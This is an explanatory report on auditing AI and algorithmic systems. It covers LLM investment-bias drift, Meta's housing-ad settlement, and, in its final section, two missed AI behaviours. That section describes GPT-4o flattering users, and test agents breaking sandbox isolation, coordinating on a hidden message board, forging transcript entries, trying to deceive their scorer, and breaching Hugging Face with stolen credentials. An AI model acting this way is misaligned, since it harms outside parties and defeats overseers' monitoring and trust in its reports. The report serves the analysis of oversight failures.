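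GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Facchini mostly reports such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. By this measure, the premium for elite founders fell from 0.47 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.52) to 0.37 (0.32 to 0.42), and five weeks later it was 0.38. Some other effects changed more. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names more than founders with white American names (d = 0.30), but a year later this difference had disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%.

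### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a provider can change what a customer receives under the same name. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began to route all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model and 24 days after Facchini had audited it. A fund that used Gemini 3.7 Flash was now using a different model, even if it had not changed its own software.

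In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example its safety filters, default settings or hardware. Anthropic made such a change on 1 July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter.

An auditor with black-box access cannot tell the two apart, so Facchini claims only that queries to the name GPT-4.1 returned different answers, and offers version drift as an interpretation. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it has published nothing showing that it made such a change between the audits.

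### How much of the change could be noise

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in its choice of words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that the probabilities a model computes also depend slightly on which other requests the provider processes at the same moment and on which processors it uses. When they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, these probabilities fluctuated around an average.

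With 5,400 answers per run, this kind of randomness is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the elite premium. The 95% interval for the change, −0.17 to −0.03, excludes zero but applies only to the 36 names in the audit. To generalise to founders with other names, Facchini treats each name as one observation, and the fall is then no longer statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if nothing had really changed, is 0.084, or 0.585 after a correction for testing nine effects. The model may still have changed, because this analysis could reliably detect only a change of about 0.18 or more.

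The claim that GPT-4.1 changed rests mainly on a joint test of all nine effects, which gave a p-value of 0.005. This result deserves some caution because the p-value appears to come from a standard formula that can exaggerate significance when the number of names is small. For the single effects, Facchini used a resampling method designed for that situation. The five-week comparison, meant to show how little GPT-4.1 varies in the short term, also has no joint test. It found no significant change in any single effect, but neither did the thirteen-month comparison by the same strict measure.

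The elite premiums of two other models changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that was significant even at the level of names. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, which was not significant at that level. Its premium had also varied within a single run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. GPT-4.1 was much steadier over those five weeks, but Facchini ran only one repeat per model and so could not estimate how much a model normally varies from run to run.

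The prompts of 2025 and 2026 were identical to the last character, so changes in wording cannot explain the results. The evidence for which model answered in 2025 is weaker. The software used that year did not record the model, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far, so only the surviving code shows that the first answers came from GPT-4.1. Future auditors may not be able to keep the settings constant, because Google deprecated its randomness setting in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept one.

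### Same direction, different size

Facchini also tested newer models from the same four providers. The table gives the premium in euros, counting a refusal to invest as zero, with Cohen's d in brackets.

| Provider | Model in September 2025 | Premium | Successor in September 2026 | Premium | Successor's d in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €16,950 (0.47) | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 (0.34) | 0.17 |
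| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 (0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 (0.41) | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 (0.24) | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €75,055 (0.77) | 0.84 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 (0.23) | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 (0.51) | 0.57 |

Whether a successor looks more biased can depend on the measure and the test date. Mistral's premium fell in euros, but it more than doubled in d because the newer model's offers varied much less. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium was nearly twice GPT-4.1's in euros when Facchini tested both on the same day in September 2026. Five weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol's premium had dropped to about €12,000, slightly less than GPT-4.1's.

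The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the extra amount given to elite founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the bias had decreased.

The premium was positive in all 16 runs, which covered ten models. In October 2026, Facchini also tested six models on six startups, from accounting software to a market for second-hand children's clothes. The premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Within each of the other five models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. These differences are bigger than GPT-4.1's change over a year. Facchini gave every model the startups in the same order,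 so some of the variation could come from changes during the run. Even so, the premium for one type of startup may be a poor guide to the premium for another on the same day.

Facchini concludes that the bias is shared by the whole class of models, but that the evidence applies only to one model on one date. The first claim has decent support for this task. But Facchini chose the elite premium partly because a suitable test needed a bias present in every model, which makes its persistence less surprising. Facchini also worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds. The suggested cause, that providers train on similar data, remains untested. GPT-4.1's preference for French names, if it was real, lasted less than a year in that model.

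### When a result expires

Facchini defines an audit result as valid for as long as it accurately describes what users get when they call the model by name. This is stricter than most users of an audit need. Suppose a fund requires the elite premium to stay below a d of 0.20. GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and would fail again in 2026, so the old conclusion still holds even though the number is out of date. If the limit were 0.40, the measured premium would have failed in 2025 but passed in 2026, and the fund would need a new audit.

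A smaller effect in the same direction therefore does not by itself mean the evidence is out of date. Facchini's calculations rule out a change of 0.20 in the elite premium, but not a change of 0.10. An auditor could avoid this ambiguity by stating in advance how large a change would affect her conclusion.

The case for letting an audit expire is stronger when the provider replaces the model, as the DeepSeek results show. But the old audit is still evidence about decisions a fund made with the old model, so a founder rejected by a fund that used DeepSeek-V3.1 in 2025 could cite it.

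### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Researchers had argued before about what a change in a model's answers means. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

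Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised study, accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that answered "composite" nearly every time would get the June score. The March score may not reflect real skill either, because about two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to prevent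 this shortcut, which may be why the two teams' results for March differ.

The results for programming are open to a similar objection. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no loss of ability in such results, but agreed that a change in behaviour can break products built on a model. A company that ran the code without removing the marks would have had this problem.

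Chen and colleagues did separate change from noise in one test. In June, GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% or 7.0%. This is clearer evidence of a change than the results for GPT-4.1. However, OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, so the study shows the effect of replacing a model, not a change in a supposedly fixed one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which the name did not change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can update the model behind that name without changing the name.

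### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined the public documents and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. OpenAI and Mistral say they give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Anthropic states 60 days and Together AI two to three weeks, while Google states no minimum for stable models. These periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. One person classified the documents with help from a language model, so the details could contain errors.

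Mistral gave three months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 instead of the promised six. OpenAI also gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but the notice gives no reason. These were the only two cases in which Facchini could compare the promised notice with the notice given. OpenAI's list also includes models, such as GPT-5 and o3, that received the full six months.

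Facchini stresses that no provider gives a full year's notice. Deployers can manage with less if they have time to audit the replacement before they switch. Three months could be enough for a test of 5,400 answers, provided the deployer knows which model to test. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, but nobody has yet published results for it on the investment test. Google's redirect is harder to prepare for because its changelog entry has the same date as the change. Facchini found no document that obliges a provider to warn anyone about version drift.

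### Version records and new audits

During the dispute over GPT-4, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023). Facchini proposes that every response carry a version record listing the requested model, the model that answered and a fingerprint, which is a code meant to reveal changes in the system. Deployers should keep these records along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. They should run a new audit after any retirement notice, redirect or changed fingerprint, however recent the last one was.

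A record of which model gave each answer would have removed the doubt about GPT-4.1's answers in 2025, and could have alerted a fund to Google's redirect on the first day. It would not have been enough for Claude Fable 5.1, because the model name returned with each answer stayed the same while the premium rose. The deployer also has to trust the provider to keep an honest record, unless secure hardware or a cryptographic proof ties each answer to a particular model.

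Deployers can look for some changes themselves. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and request one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. They repeat the request several times, average the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens, and test whether the averages have changed since an earlier date. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, while a method that repeats 100 exam questions would cost $332. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services that run open-weight models.

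Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs. An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has changed how it treats people, since a change of processor can trigger one. After an alarm, a fund could repeat the investment test on a few of its usual startups and order a full audit if the premium had moved by more than a preset tolerance.

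## Facebook's ad delivery and the monitored settlement

A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta to repeat an audit every four months, showing that the people who saw housing ads on its platforms resembled the people the advertisers had chosen to reach. Part of the department's complaint concerned a bias that arose when Facebook decided which of the chosen users would see an ad, so nobody could find it by reading the advertiser's settings.

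### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook supplies the text and picture, chooses an audience and sets a budget. Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that person, and usually bids on each advertiser's behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that the ad with the highest total value wins:

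total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

Suppose an employer wants to show a job ad to all adults in a city, and Facebook bids $10 per click on its behalf. If Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 2% of women would click, the ad is worth $0.20 in every auction, leaving aside the quality score. If rival ads are worth $0.15 for a typical man and $0.25 for a typical woman, because shops pay more to reach women, the job ad wins the auctions for men and loses those for women. Suppose instead that rival ads are worth $0.20 for everyone, but Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women would click. The job ad is worth $0.30 for men and $0.10 for women, and again reaches only men. The employer's settings are the same in both cases and do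 not mention sex.

### Prices and predictions

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic bias?*, gave evidence for the effect of prices. They ran ads for careers in science and technology, and Facebook showed them to more men than women. Women were more likely to click, so an auction based only on predicted clicks should have favoured them. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women's higher response rate made them more expensive to reach, so the ads lost more of the auctions for women.

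In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this idea by running identical ads for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ads at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This fits the price explanation, because a bigger budget allows Facebook to win more expensive auctions. The evidence is indirect, though, because Facebook does not tell advertisers what each viewer cost.

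The researchers then kept the budget constant and changed the content. Facebook showed a bodybuilding ad to over 75% men and a cosmetics ad to over 90% women, mostly because of the pictures. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although click rates had not changed significantly. In another test, they made the pictures almost fully transparent, so users saw only a white square. Among all US adults, ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female ones. Because users could not see the pictures, Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

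Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 types of job to the same target audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. Ads for lumber jobs reached over 90% men and over 70% white users, while ads for janitor jobs reached over 65% women and over 75% Black users. All the job ads faced the same competitors, so prices alone cannot explain why they reached different groups. Among housing ads, the share of Black viewers ranged from 51% to over 72%.

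Facebook does not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from where Facebook reported showing the ad. They used North Carolina voter records to build an audience in which the Black voters lived in some parts of the state and the white voters in others. About 10% of deliveries fell outside these areas. They caution that their results may not hold for every lumber job ad, and that a skewed audience is not in itself illegal discrimination. A skew matters more in ads for jobs and housing, where US law prohibits discriminatory advertising, than in ads for cosmetics.

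This is emergent behaviour, since Facebook designed the auction to find people likely to respond, and an employer can get an all-male audience without wanting one. An auditor who tested only the prediction model could find equal scores for men and women and miss the effect of prices. Ali and colleagues cite theoretical work by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, who showed that components that are fair on their own can produce unfair results together.

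### The 2022 settlement

An earlier remedy had dealt only with advertisers' settings. To settle lawsuits in 2019, Facebook stopped advertisers from choosing audiences for housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. It also modified a tool that finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Imana and colleagues report that Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues later found the modified tool's audiences were still biased.

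The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta also covered ad delivery. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, and agreed to stop using the modified tool for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The system compares the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with the actual audience, which is everyone who sees the housing ad.

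"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. Meta calculates each group's share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience over those 30 days, and its share of the views of the housing ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of eligible views − group's share of the ad's views |

If men account for 50% of eligible views and 65% of the housing ad's views, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. To match the eligible split, 15% of the ad's views would have to move from men to women. For race, Meta uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

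VRS measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs, then raises or lowers the bids for particular viewers to reduce it. A machine-learning module chooses the direction from the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, without receiving that person's sex or race. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on the minimum share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
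|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The targets took effect in stages. *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, STL.News' reprint of the department's January 2023 announcement, gives the end of 2023 as the deadline for keeping 91.7% of the larger ads within the 10% limit for sex and 81.0% within the 10% limit for estimated race. Even after that deadline, the remaining 19% could exceed the limit for race by any amount.

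The agreement gave Meta strong influence over these figures. While Meta developed VRS, it had to update the department every month on its tests and then propose targets. A company that has already tested its system can propose targets it expects to meet. The department also saw the test results and could refuse the proposed targets, but targets set this way are better at preventing a later decline than at forcing a company to improve further.

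### Reports every four months

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the independent reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid Guidehouse's fees. Every four months, Meta had to submit a compliance report, and Guidehouse either verified it or explained why it could not. After a failure, Meta had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem. After two failures in a row, the parties could begin a dispute procedure that could end in court.

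In July 2023, before the deadline for the full targets, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the reviewer had verified compliance for the first period. The Justice Department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists the dates but not the results of five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, one of which Guidehouse updated in December 2024.

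The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026. At the same pace, Guidehouse would have issued five more reports by then. The case page dates from January 2025 and lists none of them, so it doesn't show whether Meta met the targets in the last year and a half of the term, or whether the parties extended the agreement. Meta's duties applied only during the term, so without an extension the settlement no longer requires Meta to run VRS or report on it.

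The arrangement had advantages over the audits described earlier. Meta had to report on every housing ad with at least 300 views, so it could not improve its results by recognising an auditor's questions and treating them differently. If a later change to the auction had made delivery more skewed, the next report should have shown it, whereas a one-off audit in 2023 would have missed it. Meta also had numerical targets that a court could enforce, while New York's bias audits have no minimum score.

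Guidehouse relied on Meta's own figures, however. For each ad, it received a coded identifier, the number of views by group and Meta's calculation of the variance. It repeated the arithmetic, worked out how many ads met each limit and compared the result with the targets. Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no privileged access to Meta's internal data, so it could find a mistake in the calculation more easily than a wrong count. It could ask for more information only if it needed it to verify the agreed targets.

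Meta also added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and did not tell Guidehouse how much. Imana and colleagues point out that this would complicate any independent check, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to the noise. They question whether the figures needed this protection when only a reviewer bound by confidentiality would see them.

### An outside test of the correction

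Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's cooperation by running 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on VRS. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta can reject a housing ad that lacks the label. Each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records.

For race, the variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS. With VRS it was below 10% in every case and below 5% in 15 of them. For sex, there was less to correct, because the variance without VRS was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the VRS ads as a substitute. This makes the VRS ads look closer to the target than they might otherwise, because the target comes from the same ads. But the researchers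 also estimated what proportion of each group in their lists had Facebook accounts, and the proportions were nearly the same. The result for race is therefore fairly convincing evidence that VRS worked as intended on these ads.

On average, ads with VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons with an ad for a hair product, which Facebook would normally show mostly to Black women, VRS reduced the number of viewers in both groups. The audience became more balanced because one group shrank more than the other. The settlement allows this "levelling down" because it sets no minimum number of people an ad must reach. Guidehouse received no information about costs, so it could not have reported this effect.

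The researchers compared VRS with a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally between four separate ads for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four ads reached more people in each group than a single ad with VRS, so much of the extra cost seems to come from Meta's design. However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of views, so the experiment is stronger evidence about cost than about balance. Meta would also have to split the budget itself, because most advertisers do not know the race of their audience.

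### What the targets left out

Meta had to balance views rather than the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women have equal shares of eligible views, the variance is zero. Counting people reached instead of views would solve this problem.

The targets also weight every ad above the threshold equally, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the race target while most views came from ads outside the limit. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta had done this. They recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes and want the reviewer to check which ads miss the limit.

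Race is harder to measure than sex, which most users state in their profiles. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and errors in those estimates can make a skew look smaller than it is. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half white, but 65% of an ad's views go to white users. The true variance is 0.15. If the method misclassifies a random 20% of each group as the other, the measured share of white viewers is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, and the measured variance is 0.09, which is within the limit. More reports would not correct this error, because each would repeat it.

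The Justice Department's complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta's *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) also mentioned age, but it did not become part of the targets. VRS compares an ad's viewers with its eligible audience, so it does not correct a skew in that audience. When Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters, the viewers of the ads with VRS were still about 42% Black and 58% white, because fewer of the Black voters matched a Facebook account.

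Job and credit ads had weaker protection than housing ads. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to them, but did not have to meet the housing targets. Imana and colleagues tested the difference with their hair-product ad. Black users made up about 43% to 44% of the people it reached when it was labelled as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, which was close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. The test covers only one ad with three audiences, but it gives reason to doubt that Meta's announcement of wider coverage meant equal treatment. Members of the same research group had found skewed delivery of job ads in 2021 and education ads in 2024, and thought the skew might break anti-discrimination law.

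These outside audits could test ad types that Guidehouse did not examine and effects that Meta did not have to report. But a few dozen small ads cannot show how Meta treats all housing ads over several years. A reviewer with Meta's full records could show this and also run test ads to check the records, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

Neither the compliance figures nor the test ads show whether anyone found a home. A more balanced audience gives more people from an under-served group a chance to respond, but a landlord can still reject them, and the advertised home may be too expensive. The Justice Department would have needed information on enquiries and tenancies to measure whether people found homes, and the settlement did not require Meta to collect it.

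## Two behaviours that testing missed: GPT-4o's flattery and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The Justice Department could set targets for Meta's housing ads because outside researchers had already found the skew. Auditors have a harder job when nobody knows which behaviour to look for. OpenAI missed two such behaviours in its own models. The first was excessive flattery in a 2025 version of ChatGPT, and the second was unauthorised cooperation in 2026 between agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools. OpenAI's tests were not independent audits, but an outsider who ran the same tests would probably have missed the same behaviours.

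### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains in detail how the update got through testing.

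OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

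A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change moves 10% of the weight from the main signal to the others, the honest reply still wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If three such changes move 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would find no problem with any of them.

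OpenAI tested the combined model offline with fixed sets of questions on areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

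None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A basic test would not have been difficult to design. An auditor with only black-box access could show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

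The user trial could not fill this gap, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used as a reward when training the update. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures approval. A larger trial of the same kind would mainly have measured more precisely how much users liked the model.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against some testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' warning was vague because nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. By Sunday, 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

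OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give testers' judgement more weight, even when the numbers look good, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said it would now describe even small updates and their known limitations.

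The new sycophancy tests cover one known gap. Listening to testers could help with others, because a person can notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure. But OpenAI set no threshold for how much unease among testers should stop a release, so it still has to make the same kind of judgement as in April 2025.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in software. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

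Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve by the permitted method. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

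On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents broke into the company's production systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. They gained administrator-level access to parts of those systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the rest.

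### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. The table is based mainly on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use message boards |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
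| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face cut off the intruders and disclosed the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and informed Hugging Face |

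Hugging Face thus detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own systems. OpenAI linked this activity to the attack on 20 July, when it told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials and learned that the company had already replaced two of them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' description fits the alert of 27 June better, because staff had identified both the test and the message board by then.

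The repair in early July closed the agents' route to administrator access but did not change their tendency to look for each other. The first agents in the investigators' data started on the evening of 7 July, and about 19 hours later agents were leaving messages again by a different method. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the earlier board.

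### What the agents were looking for

The two reports disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they still looked for ways to deceive the scorer, because they expected it to read their records and reject answers obtained by forbidden means, a check OpenAI had not included.

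The investigators' explanation fits the attack better than OpenAI's, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. OpenAI's account may still describe some of the earlier activity, when agents searched Hugging Face for material about their tasks. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to the investigators, the agents joined anyway because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

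The evidence for this is extensive but has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing. They could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

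The investigators also found that agents had put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently all as small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received. Both reports say the agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Even so, an auditor who relies on an agent's log needs a copy that the agent cannot change.

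METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The agreed scope excluded the training that produced the behaviour and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The only public explanation of why staff let the June test continue is therefore OpenAI's own, though it reflects poorly on the company. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

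### Why scores for single agents say little about a group

ExploitGym gives each agent a separate score, on the assumption that it works alone. Once agents can communicate, an average of those scores can badly underestimate what they can do together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a protected system. Tested separately, about one in 1,000 will succeed. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

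1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

and if the successful agent shares its method, all 1,000 can use it. The group's ability depends on its luckiest or most capable member and on how quickly information spreads.

At Hugging Face, one agent found the credentials, later found the first way to extract data from the company's servers, and shared both discoveries. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Some agents also acted as coordinators, and one of them issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

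Agents in the group also ran experiments that made no sense for an agent working alone. An agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot learn how the answer was scored. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped. Others risked ruining their own task to test an idea for the other agents. A test of one agent in one sandbox would never show this behaviour, because no other agent is there to benefit.

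The score can improve while the problem gets worse, because agents could have passed impossible tasks using the answers they had worked out together.

OpenAI had not designed the agents to cooperate in this way. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they carried this habit over to improvised channels, where training sometimes rewarded it. The cooperation was emergent behaviour, although tests of single agents could have revealed parts of it, such as searching for ways around a sandbox.

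### More tests or different tests

Repeating the same tests more often would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because they did not measure it. OpenAI needed a test that did before release. Live monitoring did catch it afterwards, when OpenAI could see reactions from many more people.

Running ExploitGym more often would have made matters worse, because it would have produced only more scores of the same kind while giving more agents a chance to cooperate. OpenAI needed to measure whether supposedly isolated agents were communicating and what they were doing with the information.

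Even a daily count of unauthorised messages could have misled an auditor. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

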